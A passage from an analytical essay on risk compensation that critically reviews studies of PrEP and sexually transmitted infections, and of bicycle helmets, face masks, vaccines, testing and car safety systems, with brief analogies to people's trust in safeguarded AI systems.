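The second step deals with eligibility. In Denmark, one way to qualify for PrEP was to have had an STI in the previous 24 weeks. Suppose that a large group of men each catch one infection a year on average, at random times, and never change their behaviour. About 37% of them will have at least one infection in any 24-week period. If a clinic gives PrEP only to those men, their infection rate over the 24 weeks before PrEP is about 2.7 a year. Once they start PrEP, it returns to one a year. PrEP would appear to have cut their infections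 by almost two thirds, even though their behaviour had not changed.

In Denmark the effect was weaker, since people could qualify in other ways, such as by having sex without a condom with more than one partner. But it still made the infection rate before PrEP higher than usual, which hid part of any increase. Leaving out the last six months before PrEP removes this distortion and raises the adjusted ratio to 1.91. This may overcorrect, because some of those infections reflected people's usual level of risk. Von Schreeb and colleagues think the true ratio is between the two adjusted figures.

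The same bias may help explain a puzzling result from the US armed forces. *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members* reports that 755 servicemen had about one-fifth the risk of an STI while on PrEP that they had while off it (hazard ratio 0.21, interval 0.11 to 0.40). PrEP doesn't act on these infections, so the two periods probably differed in some other way.

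Von Schreeb and colleagues plotted STIs among Danish PrEP users week by week and found that infections began to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP. They conclude that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks, and that its association with STIs is "not indicative of risk compensation". The first conclusion is plausible. PrEP is unlikely to have caused infections that people caught months before they started it, unless some took more risks early because they knew they would soon be protected.

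The second conclusion doesn't follow. The rise began within the 24-week window in which an STI qualified someone for PrEP, so the entry rule would have produced some of it even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Testing also increased in those weeks. Even if people started PrEP during a risky period, PrEP could still have led them to take more risks, or to keep taking them for longer. The study had no data on behaviour and no comparison group that could settle this.

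The range from 1.35 to 1.91 also can't be read as the effect of PrEP. Neither figure adjusts for changes over time in how common STIs were, and because each person was followed first before PrEP and then on it, those changes could be mistaken for an effect of PrEP. The COVID-19 pandemic also fell in the middle of the study. Like Rojas Castro and colleagues, von Schreeb and colleagues define risk compensation as a full offset.

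### Existing trends and earlier use of PrEP

If infections were already increasing before PrEP, a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate PrEP's effect. McManus, Grulich and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Trends in Rates of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, tried to allow for this in New South Wales, Australia, where a public programme gave PrEP to almost 10,000 people in about two years. They selected 2,404 men who had taken at least two STI tests in the year before joining. These men averaged 3.2 tests a year before PrEP and 4.5 in their first year on it, so testing increased much less than in Denmark. The researchers also counted each man as positive at most once per quarter.

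Before PrEP, an average of 19.5% of the men tested each quarter had chlamydia or gonorrhoea. Afterwards the average was 22.9%, a relative increase of 17%. But the share with an STI had been growing by 8% per quarter before PrEP, did not jump when men joined the programme, and then levelled off. McManus and colleagues conclude that studies that ignore earlier trends may overestimate the effect of PrEP.

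That warning is sound, but the entry rules may partly explain the researchers' own trend. A recent rectal infection or syphilis could qualify a man for the programme, and the period before PrEP included infections that clinics found around the time he joined. When the researchers left out the 90 days around enrolment, the difference between the trends could have been due to chance. In that analysis, rectal gonorrhoea jumped by 46% (4% to 105%) at the start of PrEP, although it was one of several types of infection they examined.

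*Routine Data Analysis of HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Use* (Valbert, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) examined the insurance records of 7,102 PrEP users in Germany from January 2019 to March 2020. After the first recorded PrEP prescription, chlamydia diagnoses went from 17.5 to 17.6 per 100 person-years, gonorrhoea from 29.1 to 30.7, and syphilis from 14.6 to 13.6. None of these changes was statistically significant, even though the study could not adjust for any increase in testing, which could have raised the number of diagnoses. However, some people may have taken PrEP before their first recorded prescription, which would make the before-and-after comparison less reliable.

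But public insurance began to cover PrEP for everyone at risk only in September 2019, and many people paid for it themselves before then. Valbert and colleagues cite an estimate of about 8,900 users in Germany in May 2019, and they estimate that about 11,900 publicly insured people used PrEP during their study. Many people may therefore have already been on PrEP in the "before" period, so the comparison could miss a change from when they first started. The records also cover an average of less than five months on insured PrEP.

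### More infections, but not more people infected

*Sexually transmitted infections among pre-exposure prophylaxis users in a Swedish multi-centre cohort* (Herder, Månsson and colleagues, 2025) followed 199 PrEP users at three clinics. After they started PrEP, the rate of chlamydia and gonorrhoea infections rose by 56%, from 48.7 to 76.3 per 100 person-years, but visits for testing rose by 75%. The share of tests that were positive was 23.6% before PrEP and 21.2% on it, a difference that could be due to chance.

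The number of people with chlamydia or gonorrhoea fell from 42 to 39 a year. The 270 infections on PrEP were in 71 people, one of whom had 18. A comparison that counted infected people rather than infections, as PROUD's did, would not have shown the increase.

More frequent testing may account for some of the repeat infections, since a man who gets treated quickly can catch the same infection again, while an untreated man has one long infection. Some of the increase may also have been unrelated to PrEP, because gonorrhoea in Sweden had been rising by about 15% a year before the pandemic. With 199 people and no comparison group, Herder and colleagues could not separate these causes.

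### Testing everyone on the same schedule

Researchers can avoid much of the testing bias by testing people who take PrEP and people who don't on the same schedule. Mesner, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, testing 397 young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles every six months. They used each man's PrEP status at one visit to predict what happened over the next six months, so the recorded PrEP use came before the behaviour.

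Mesner and colleagues found that men reported 2.5 more partners without a condom over the next six months when on PrEP than when not (interval 1.5 to 3.5). At the start, PrEP users had averaged 8.2 such partners and the other men 3.3, so the researchers adjusted for each man's earlier number. This reduces confounding by indication but can't fully remove it, because a man who starts PrEP when he has just become single, for example, may expect more partners than his past suggests.

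Yet men had no more chlamydia or gonorrhoea while on PrEP. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly new infections occur, was 0.75 (0.45 to 1.27). The interval includes a 27% higher rate of new infections, so it doesn't rule out a modest increase.

Mesner and colleagues suggest that routine testing made up for the extra partners, because early treatment gives men less time to infect others. But men on PrEP also had 2.3 times the odds of having an STI test outside the study, and the researchers counted few results from those tests. Infections that another clinic found and cured between study visits usually went uncounted. This would happen more often among men on PrEP, so it could hide an increase in new infections, even though testing everyone on the same schedule removed the usual testing bias.

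A study from Kenya also largely avoided that problem. Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues (2026), in *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, followed 650 women from family planning clinics for a year. Clinic staff offered all of them PrEP, and 389 started it at once. The researchers collected urine from both groups during follow-up but tested it for chlamydia and gonorrhoea only after the study ended. The results therefore couldn't lead to treatment during the study, when clinics treated women based on symptoms alone.

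Of the women who started PrEP, 19.2% had at least one infection, compared with 18.9% of those who declined it. The adjusted relative risk was 1.11 (0.76 to 1.61). Both groups had the same tests, so this is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison that PrEP does not inevitably lead to more infections. But the interval allows for a 61% increase, and the women chose whether to take PrEP.

These women also already used condoms too rarely for use to fall much. About 90% reported not using a condom the last time they had sex, both at the start and a year later, with no difference between the groups. Women who started PrEP were 1.54 times as likely to report a new partner in the past three months (1.01 to 2.37), but 12% of them had reported one at enrolment, compared with 7% of those who declined. The researchers did not adjust for this earlier difference when they compared new partners,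 so it may explain the result.

Women who consistently took PrEP had about half the infection risk of women who never took it, and those who took it inconsistently had a higher risk than either group. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the most likely explanation is that women who take pills reliably are also more careful in other ways. Similarly, AI users who read every approval prompt could have fewer accidents because they are more careful in general, even if the prompts don't prevent any.

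### Checking what people report

Nearly all the findings about condoms and partners rely on what participants reported. In the Benin study of sex workers, Giguère and colleagues checked participants' reports by testing vaginal swabs from 255 women for two traces of semen: prostate-specific antigen, a protein that can remain for up to two days, and Y-chromosome DNA, which can remain for up to 14. The women did not learn the purpose of these tests until the study was over, so they had no reason to adjust their answers to match the results.

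At the start, 17% of the women tested positive for the protein despite saying they had not had unprotected sex in the past two days. Over two years, the share who reported unprotected sex in the past 14 days fell from 53% to 27%, but the DNA results did not change significantly. The women appear to have changed their answers more than their behaviour. Staff repeatedly counselled them about condoms, which may have made them more reluctant to admit having unprotected sex.

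The two-year comparison is weak because the researchers followed only 30 of the women for the full period. When they gave more weight to women who resembled those who had left, the fall in reported unprotected sex could have been due to chance. The first-year result is more reliable. Reports of unprotected sex in the past two days fell from 27% to 18%, and this fall remained after reweighting, while the protein results did not change.

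The semen markers also miss many instances of unprotected sex. Only 3% to 7% of exposed women still test positive for the protein by the end of the two days, and only about 12% still test positive for the DNA after 14 days. A small increase in unprotected sex could therefore have gone unnoticed. But the tests should miss about the same share at every visit, so they are more useful for tracking changes in unprotected sex than for measuring how common it is.

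The study also shows that STI rates can change without a change in behaviour. After reweighting, the share of women with an STI fell from 15.8% to 2.1% over two years, but the semen markers did not fall. Giguère and colleagues think regular screening and free treatment are the more likely cause of the fall in STIs. However, that fall disappeared when they reweighted the results and looked only at the first year. *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* reports a similar fall in Germany among 1,017 men, most of whom used PrEP. Chlamydia fell by 24% and gonorrhoea by 26% while researchers screened the men every three months.

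None of the cohorts of men had a comparable check on self-reports. The true increase in condomless sex on PrEP is larger than the reported one if counselling makes men hide it, and smaller if being on PrEP makes it less embarrassing to admit. Surveys of AI users have the same weakness. Employees whose managers keep reminding them to check an AI system's work may say they check more when they don't. A log of the files they opened would be better evidence.

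### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding is that some men have more sex without condoms while on PrEP. Studies in several cities, using different designs, found this. Researchers in Los Angeles measured sex without condoms after the men had used PrEP and adjusted for their earlier behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from men who already used condoms inconsistently. The studies of women in Kenya and Benin found no such change, so the finding may not apply to people who are less able to give up condoms or have less reason to.

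The evidence that PrEP causes a large rise in STIs is much weaker. More testing accounts for much of the doubling in Denmark and could account for the increase in Sweden. The results from Los Angeles, Kenya and PROUD are all consistent with either no true increase or one of about a quarter, but not with a doubling.

Any extra risk has done little to weaken PrEP's protection against HIV among people who take their pills. Nobody in the Swedish cohort caught HIV. In Los Angeles, 17 men did, but none reported being on PrEP at the time. Four women in Kenya also caught it, and none had taken PrEP consistently. These numbers are small, but they fit the earlier calculation that it takes a large increase in risk to offset a highly effective measure.

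The STI results do mean changing that calculation, which assumed that uncovered harm grows in proportion to the number of risky acts. PrEP comes with regular STI tests and treatment, which can reduce the harm from each act even though the drug itself doesn't. This could be why men in Los Angeles had more partners without condoms but didn't get more infections. If so, STI rates reflect both riskier behaviour and better care, and a flat rate can hide a change in behaviour.

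## Population trends in condom use and infections

Trials and clinic cohorts leave out many of the people whose behaviour PrEP might change. They include few men who always used condoms, and they can't show whether people who never take PrEP become less careful because others take it. Surveys and infection counts for whole cities or countries can cover both groups, but they are also affected by other changes in those places.

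### Trends that began before PrEP

Condom use among gay and bisexual men was falling long before PrEP became common. *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Holt, Lea and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had been declining gradually in Melbourne and Sydney for more than 15 years. STIs were rising too. In the United States, reported cases of infectious syphilis rose from about 6,000 in 2000 to about 16,000 in 2012, the year regulators first approved PrEP. Traeger, whose meta-analysis found more STIs among men on PrEP, made the same point about timing in an email quoted in BC-CfE's *‘Game-changer’ HIV prevention drug could be leading to lower condom use*, calling PrEP "perhaps just one of many contributors".

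Effective HIV treatment is another likely contributor. It can suppress the virus enough that a person no longer passes it on through sex, which makes sex without a condom less dangerous. If men responded by using fewer condoms, that was also risk compensation, but for a different protection. Many also relied on serosorting, choosing partners they believed had the same HIV status. *Characteristics of gay and bisexual men* reports that in Australian surveys from 2013, 46.9% of HIV-negative men who had condomless sex with casual partners often used serosorting and 40.5% often used condoms.

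Dating apps may have increased STIs by making new partners easier to find, even among men who used condoms as often as before. Wider testing also increases diagnoses, even when infections have not become more common.

### Melbourne and Sydney during the PrEP rollout

Holt and colleagues used annual surveys that recruit gay and bisexual men at venues and events, and more recently online. Between 2013 and 2017, 16,827 respondents reported having casual partners in the previous six months. The surveys cover the years before and during the very fast rollout of large public PrEP programmes, which began in March 2016. The table combines the study's figures with some from aidsmap's *Rapid change in Australian gay men’s safer sex practices*. The last two rows cover only men with casual partners.

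| Share of men | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-negative men who used PrEP | 2% | 7% | 24% |
| All men who always used condoms | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| Men not on PrEP who always used condoms | 49% | 46% | 40% |

The share of men who always used condoms fell by 4 percentage points over three years, then by 11 points in a single year. Holt and colleagues conclude that PrEP is the most likely cause. The sudden drop is better evidence for this than a steady decline would be, because slow changes such as better treatment would not normally produce it.

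Some of the drop in condom use came from PrEP users, none of whom reported always using condoms with casual partners. But condom use also fell among men not on PrEP, and the share of them who had condomless sex with casual partners rose from 30% in 2013 to 39% in 2017. Holt and colleagues call this community-level risk compensation, meaning that a protection changes the behaviour of people who don't have it.

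The surveys question different men each year, so the fall in consistent condom use among men not on PrEP could partly reflect who left that group. If men who always used condoms switched to PrEP and then stopped using condoms, the rate among the remaining men would fall even if none of them had changed. In 2017 there were 2,986 men not on PrEP and 652 on it. By a rough calculation from these counts, switching alone would explain the fall from 49% to 40% only if about nine in ten of the PrEP users had previously always used condoms. That is unlikely, because most men got PrEP through studies that aimed to enrol people at high risk of HIV. If none of the PrEP users had always used condoms, their leaving would have raised the rate among the remaining men to about 60%, so the change in that group may be larger than it looks. Either way, some men who had always used condoms probably stopped.

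Holt and colleagues suggest that non-users might give up condoms because they think HIV has become rarer, or because they have sex with men who are on PrEP and therefore very unlikely to have HIV. Either reason can be sound, so some of the extra condomless sex may have carried little risk of HIV. The surveys covered behaviour over six months rather than each encounter, so they can't show how often this was true. Vogt quotes the research team as saying, on whether non-users relax because others take PrEP, "Our data suggest but don't prove that."

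The extra condomless sex did not leave a larger share of the whole population exposed. Men who had condomless sex with casual partners without taking PrEP made up 31% of all men with casual partners in 2016 and 29% in 2017. This share could fall even as condomless sex rose among non-users, because the non-users were a shrinking group. (The paper also gives 30% for 2013, but its other counts fit only if two digits in that year's total were swapped, which would make the figure 27%.) New HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell by 16% in Victoria and 11% in New South Wales between 2016 and 2017, so any offset from riskier behaviour was too small to prevent a fall in HIV.

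UNSW's *Lancet HIV paper garners international attention* (2018) reports that some news coverage suggested PrEP was causing "complacency" or more STIs. The surveys are poor evidence about STIs because the PrEP studies test participants every three months, which creates testing bias.

A similar change had happened earlier in San Francisco. Between 2011 and 2014, PrEP use among HIV-negative men rose from zero to 9.6%, and consistent condom use fell from 30.5% to 17.5%. Even if every new PrEP user had always used condoms before and then stopped, they would account for only about 10 points of the 13-point drop. Either other men changed their behavior in response to PrEP, or condom use was falling for other reasons.

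Similarly, someone who uses an obscure AI system with few safeguards may trust it because well-known systems are carefully protected.

### Falling infections and the spread of doxycycline

Recent falls in STIs in the United States and England would be surprising if PrEP reliably pushed infections up. In the United States, combined cases of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis fell by 9% in 2024, the third annual fall in a row, according to CDC's *Sexually Transmitted Infections Surveillance, 2024 (Provisional)* (2025). PrEP use grew over the same period. In England, a record 111,123 people used PrEP in 2024, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *HIV Action Plan monitoring and evaluation framework* (2026). Total diagnoses of new STIs there fell by 8.3% the next year.

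But infections have not always fallen when PrEP use has increased greatly. Gesund.at's *Rekordanstieg bei bakteriellen Geschlechtskrankheiten in Europa* (2026) reports that STIs across Europe reached a record level in 2024, the same year they fell in the United States.

The falls are also hard to interpret because more people now take doxycycline, an antibiotic, after sex to prevent STIs. Clinics often offer it to people on PrEP, the group in which researchers look for risk compensation. CIDRAP's *Preemptive prescribing of an antibiotic significantly reduced STI rates* reports that it significantly reduced STIs among PrEP patients at one San Francisco clinic. Metro Weekly, citing CDC data, reports that measures such as doxycycline have helped curb the three infections nationally.

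Doxycycline turns some of PrEP's uncovered harm into covered harm. Suppose that condomless sex increases by 30%, that men take doxycycline after half of these encounters, and that it prevents 70% of the syphilis infections they would otherwise get from them. Syphilis then changes to

1.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.845

times its former level. Infections fall by about 15% even though men are taking more risk. Doxycycline could also increase that risk itself, because fear of other STIs is one of the remaining reasons for PrEP users to use condoms.

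Separate US figures for men and women help a little, because most PrEP users are men. Gonorrhoea fell by 9.7% in men and 10.1% in women in 2024, so something other than changes among PrEP users must explain much of the decline. Infectious syphilis fell by 24.5% in men and 13.8% in women. Doxycycline could explain that difference, because it works better against syphilis than against gonorrhoea and its users are mostly men who have sex with men. But the US counts do not distinguish these men from other men, and they depend on how many people get tested. Healthbeat's *Are STIs truly declining, or is our data just not very good?* (2025) raises the possibility that the improvement isn't real.

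England's figures are more detailed. UKHSA's *Sexually transmitted infections and screening for chlamydia in England* (2026) reports diagnoses for men who have sex with men, so subtracting these from the totals gives approximate figures for everyone else.

| Change in diagnoses in England, 2024 to 2025 | Men who have sex with men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea | −6% | −17% |
| Chlamydia | −14% | −10% |
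| Infectious syphilis | −19% | −3% |

The total number of sexual health screens barely changed, so less testing is unlikely to explain the falls among men who have sex with men. But it probably explains some of the fall in chlamydia among everyone else, because young women had 9.4% fewer chlamydia tests.

The table cannot show how PrEP affected infection rates, because the groups differ in many ways besides PrEP use. In the group where PrEP is common, gonorrhoea fell more slowly but syphilis fell much faster, so the same table could be used to argue that PrEP held back the decline in gonorrhoea or that it does no harm.

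Doxycycline may again explain part of the pattern, but infections had already started to fall before England's first national guideline on using it to prevent syphilis came out in June 2025. Clinics began offering a vaccine against gonorrhoea that August. UKHSA thinks these measures may account for some of the decline but that it is too early to tell. UKHSA's *University freshers urged to use condoms as STI cases remain high* (2025) reports that infectious syphilis cases fell from 2,320 in the last quarter of 2024 to 2,030 in the first quarter of 2025, and gonorrhoea cases from 18,250 to 15,920. A change between two quarters could be seasonal, and some men may have obtained doxycycline before the guideline.

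Antibiotics can't prevent genital herpes, which is caused by a virus, so it offers another check on whether behaviour changed. First episodes among men who have sex with men fell by only 1.5% in 2025, while syphilis fell by 19%. If these men had become much more careful, herpes would probably have fallen more, although condoms protect against it only partly. The small change in herpes suggests that the drop in syphilis came more from prevention or treatment than from safer behaviour. These figures don't show whether PrEP had increased risk-taking in earlier years.

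PrEP protects against HIV, and UK HIV diagnoses fell by 9%, from 3,117 in 2024 to 2,823 in 2025, according to Bi Community News' *New HIV diagnoses decrease again* (2026). Treatment and testing also affect the number of diagnoses, so the fall can't be credited to PrEP alone.

### Comparisons that can separate PrEP from other causes

A national trend reflects PrEP and everything else that changed, so it can't establish or refute risk compensation. Dating apps can raise STI rates by giving people more partners, even without risk compensation, and better treatment can lower rates even when risk compensation occurs. *Trends in HIV incidence between 2013–2019 and association of baseline factors* describes an English clinic cohort from before doxycycline became common. The share of men who had recently had condomless sex with two or more partners rose slightly, from 38% in 2013 to 41% in 2018,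 yet recent bacterial STIs fell from 20% in 2015 to 9% in 2018.

Confounding by indication can affect whole countries too, because health authorities may expand PrEP when infections are already rising.

Researchers can project earlier trends, as Peltzman did for road deaths, but something other than PrEP may have changed the trend. A better approach, called difference-in-differences, is to compare regions that introduced PrEP early with similar regions that introduced it later. Suppose that, before the late region introduces PrEP, STIs rise by 30% in the early region and 20% in the late one. Dividing 1.3 by 1.2 gives an estimated increase of about 8% due to PrEP, provided that the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. If STIs rise similarly in the late region when it introduces PrEP, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation.

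Comparing regions captures changes among people who don't use PrEP, which comparing users with non-users in one city would miss. But it works only if PrEP use differs substantially between the regions. Melbourne and Sydney can't be compared this way, because 25% of HIV-negative men in one and 23% in the other were using PrEP in 2017. Condom use followed similar trends in both cities.

Smaller areas may differ more in PrEP use. In New South Wales, PrEP use among higher-risk men rose from 3% in 2015 to 67% in 2020, and by 2022 it was more common in areas with more gay residents, according to *Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales*. Researchers could test whether condom use fell faster where PrEP use grew faster. They would have to compare changes rather than levels, because men in different areas already protect themselves differently. *Variations in HIV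 Prevention Coverage in Subpopulations* reports that in suburbs with few gay residents, the share of men who used any method to protect themselves against HIV with casual partners rose from 68.9% in 2017 to 73.7% in 2021. That share was still lower than elsewhere.

Men also travel and meet partners from other areas, so condom use and infections in a region that gets PrEP late may start to change before PrEP arrives there. This would make the estimated effect too small. AI companies that introduce a safeguard country by country would face the same problem if people in countries still without it read about it and began to trust the system more.

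## Reviews of helmets, masks, vaccines, tests and cars

People may respond differently to other protections than they do to PrEP. Researchers have also looked for risk compensation among cyclists, drivers and people living through the COVID-19 pandemic. Systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets criteria the reviewers set in advance, cover several of these protections. Many reviews then count the studies that found risk compensation and those that did not.

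### Bicycle helmets

In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) found 23 studies on whether cyclists who wear helmets ride more dangerously, as opponents of compulsory helmets often argue. Eighteen did not support this claim, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than cyclists without.

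Eight of the 23 studies were surveys and another eight used crash records. In one crash-record study of 22,814 Spanish cyclists in crashes that caused injuries, those who had broken a traffic rule had 37% lower odds of wearing a helmet. In New South Wales, injured cyclists with helmets were less likely to have been drinking, but more likely to have been riding on roads with fast traffic. Studies like these can't show whether a helmet changed anyone's riding, because they compare people who chose helmets with people who didn't. Some of the 23 studies did not look at cycling behaviour at all. One compared children's helmet use with how much they drank, smoked, bullied others and skipped school.

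The two supporting studies came from the same British laboratory, and neither measured how people cycle. In one, the researcher rode with and without a helmet and recorded how much room drivers left when passing him. They left less when he wore it, but a later reanalysis found the difference only among cars that passed more than two metres away. In the other, people inflated a balloon on a computer screen, and those wearing a helmet took more risks than those wearing a baseball cap. That result is interesting because the helmet gave no protection in the task, but the task is very different from riding in traffic.

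Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, all of them field experiments in Norway. In the first, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill. Regular helmet users rode more slowly without their helmets, while the others rode at the same speed either way. A second experiment, with 27 people, had a similar result. The Norwegian researchers concluded that both experiments supported risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted both as not supporting it. They argue that slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that people speed up when they start wearing one.

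The reviewers' logic is right, but the findings do suggest that some cyclists adjust their speed to how protected they feel. Regular helmet users may have sped up years earlier, when they first got used to helmets, or they may slow down without one just because breaking a habit makes them uneasy. The third experiment favours the second explanation, because people who didn't usually wear helmets had time to get used to them and still didn't slow down when they took them off. If the reviewers had classified the first two experiments as the Norwegian researchers did, the count would have been four studies in favour and 16 against.

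The reviewers left out some of the best evidence, a report on New South Wales's compulsory helmet law, because it had not gone through peer review. When helmets became compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 or over who wore them rose from 25% to 77% within a year. Observers found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often afterwards. The report avoids much of the problem with the surveys, since the law made many people wear helmets who would not have chosen to. Its results could still be misleading if the law also led some of the less careful cyclists to give up cycling.

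Differences between people who choose a protection and people who don't can also produce false evidence of compensation. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) re-examined a Bordeaux study by Messiah and colleagues. The original study recruited 1,798 people borrowing bicycles and gave some of them free helmets at random. Street cameras later recorded average speeds of 19.2 km/h for men with helmets and 16.8 km/h for men without, with no such difference among women. Messiah and colleagues concluded that men compensate.

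But nobody had measured the men's speed beforehand. Radun and colleagues point out that fast riders may have been more willing to use the helmet, or that the same man may have worn it on long weekend rides and left it at home on slow trips to work. Of 20 later publications that cited the study, 15 treated it as evidence of risk compensation. Two members of Radun's team admit making the same mistake in an earlier report.

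Comparing the randomly assigned groups would have avoided this problem, but hardly anyone wore a helmet. The cameras recorded a helmet in 99 of 2,621 sightings, and 84 of those 99 were in the two groups that had received free helmets. If the sightings were spread evenly across the four groups, free helmets raised helmet use by about five percentage points. Even if wearing a helmet made someone ride 2.4 km/h faster, the average speed of the groups given free helmets would have risen by only about 0.1 km/h, which would be very hard to detect.

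### Face coverings, in the laboratory and on the street

A mask can protect both the wearer and the people nearby, so the wearer may compensate by taking more risks, or other people may compensate by coming closer. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers on both responses in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* and found no consistent effect. The results depended on the behaviour and the type of study. The table shows four of the larger groups of studies in the review. Here, a natural experiment compares places or periods with different mask rules.

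| Behaviour and type of study | More risk with masks | More risk only in some circumstances | No difference or mixed | Less risk with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance, 13 laboratory experiments | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeping a distance, 6 field experiments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaving home, 10 natural experiments | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Touching the face, 6 observational studies | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

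The first two rows show opposite effects. In most of the laboratory experiments, participants indicated how far they would like to be from characters on a screen or in virtual reality, which posed no risk of infection. Most participants saw both masked and unmasked characters, so they could guess what the researchers were testing and give the answer that seemed expected. In all but one of the field experiments, people didn't know they were in a study, and the risk of infection was real.

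People who see someone wearing a mask by choice on the street may also infer that the wearer is ill or anxious about infection, and either is a reason to keep away. This could cancel any tendency to come closer because the mask seems to make it safe. People who see masks on a screen may not make the same inference.

One laboratory experiment suggests that even the laboratory finding that people stand closer to masked people than to unmasked ones may not be risk compensation. It measured how far participants stood from others when masks weren't part of the situation. They kept about the same distance from masked characters and moved further away from unmasked ones.

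In the laboratory, researchers can measure distances exactly and compare the same person's choices across conditions, whereas some field researchers judged distances by eye. But four of the six field experiments used electronic sensors, and all four found that people kept the same distance or a greater one. The field results are therefore better evidence of how people behave, while the laboratory results are better evidence of what people think is safe with a mask. What people tell researchers about how they would use a well-protected AI system could likewise differ from how they actually use it.

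The studies of leaving home give the most support for compensation. In half of them, people went out more when mask rules were in force, perhaps because they expected others to be masked. However, governments changed other rules at the same time, and people also respond to the number of infections. The researchers adjusted for both as well as they could. Going out more added risk, but it was also a benefit in itself after months of restrictions.

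### Vaccines, and tests that only inform

People can't see a vaccine working, but they know whether they have been vaccinated. A 2025 meta-analysis by Sorrentino, Fiorilla and colleagues, *Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?*, found almost no difference in perceived risk between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In pooled data from six studies with 9,115 participants, perceived risk averaged 70.3 out of 100 among the vaccinated (95% interval 60.8 to 79.8) and 70.8 among the unvaccinated (61.9 to 79.6).

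Vaccination could make people feel safer even if vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally worried on average. In one US survey, unvaccinated people who planned to get the vaccine thought they were more likely to be infected than people who refused it. If worried people are the ones who get vaccinated, their worry may start well above that of the others and fall to the same level afterwards.

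The meta-analysis also combined only people's beliefs about their risk. Sorrentino and colleagues summarise ten studies of behaviour without combining their results. In some of these studies, between 62% and 78% of vaccinated people kept wearing masks consistently. In one study, handwashing fell by 15% and distancing by 22% after vaccination, while use of public transport rose by 18%. Everyone in that study was vaccinated, so it can't separate the vaccine's effect from the general return to normal life. People who had received booster doses took more precautions than people with fewer doses or none, probably because cautious people are more likely to get boosters.

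Medical tests are closer to AI evaluations, because neither protects anyone by itself. Millest and colleagues describe two studies of COVID-19 testing with different results. Jones Ritten and colleagues surveyed students at two large US universities and found that those who took part in testing more attended risky events, such as large indoor gatherings, more often. So did students who believed more strongly that the testing programme reduced their own risk.

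Compensation would produce that pattern, but the cause could run the other way. A student who goes to many parties has more reason to get tested, and may defend the habit by saying that testing keeps them safe. Ludema and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial of antibody tests, which show whether someone has probably had the virus before. Neither a positive nor a negative result significantly changed how well people followed precautions.

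The trial is the stronger study, but the two tests reassure people in different ways. A student in a regular testing programme may feel that the whole campus is being monitored. An antibody test gives a single result, and people may not have known how much protection a positive one implied. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that any reassuring result makes people careless. It is weaker evidence about repeated tests that people have learned to trust, which AI companies' evaluations more closely resemble.

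### Seat belts, airbags and stability control

The dispute began with cars, and researchers still disagree about Peltzman's study of the US safety rules. Rojas Castro and colleagues write that later work proved his results "erroneous". That is too sweeping if it means that drivers did not respond at all, since Crandall and Graham's reanalysis still found that drivers' behavior offset some of the rules' benefit.

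Later studies of seat-belt laws are similarly divided. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) cites one that found injuries became less severe but accidents more frequent, and another that found the laws increased deaths both inside and outside cars. An early study of airbags found that people whose cars had them drove more aggressively and put others at greater risk. A later one concluded that the drivers who chose airbags were different to begin with, and found no evidence that airbags had changed how anyone drove.

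Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) combined 23 studies and found 38% to 75% fewer of the crashes the system mainly targets, such as rollovers and cars running off the road. The results varied so much between studies that the researchers would not commit to an exact figure.

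The usual method in these studies can make risk compensation look like a benefit. Researchers rarely know how far each car travelled, so they compare the crashes that stability control is meant to prevent with crashes it shouldn't affect, usually rear-end collisions. Suppose that cars without the system have 100 rollovers and 100 rear-end collisions, and that the system cuts rollovers to 60. The estimated benefit is 40%. If drivers with the system also become careless and have 120 rear-end collisions, the ratio of rollovers to rear-end collisions drops from 0.6 to 0.5. The 20 extra collisions therefore raise the estimated benefit to 50%.

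af Wåhlberg and Dorn also looked for signs that the benefit shrank over time, as it might if drivers gradually came to rely on the system. Later studies did find slightly smaller effects, by about half a percentage point a year. But the same would happen if cautious drivers had bought the system first and ordinary drivers later. The researchers could not separate these explanations and considered the evidence for both very weak.

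They also note that drivers have adapted to anti-lock brakes, even though the technology is similar to stability control, and that some researchers believe these brakes have no overall effect on safety. One possible reason for the difference is that drivers can feel anti-lock brakes work whenever they brake hard, while many never notice stability control. Stability control's reputation may also be partly an artefact of the studies' methods.

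### Cars that warn and cars that steer

Vertlib and colleagues examined three warning systems found in newer cars in Israel, which alert drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. They matched all the speeding tickets police issued in 2018 to 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. Among models with at least one ticket, those with a warning system had roughly 11% to 14% more tickets, depending on the system, after adjustment for the number of cars, distance travelled and type of car.

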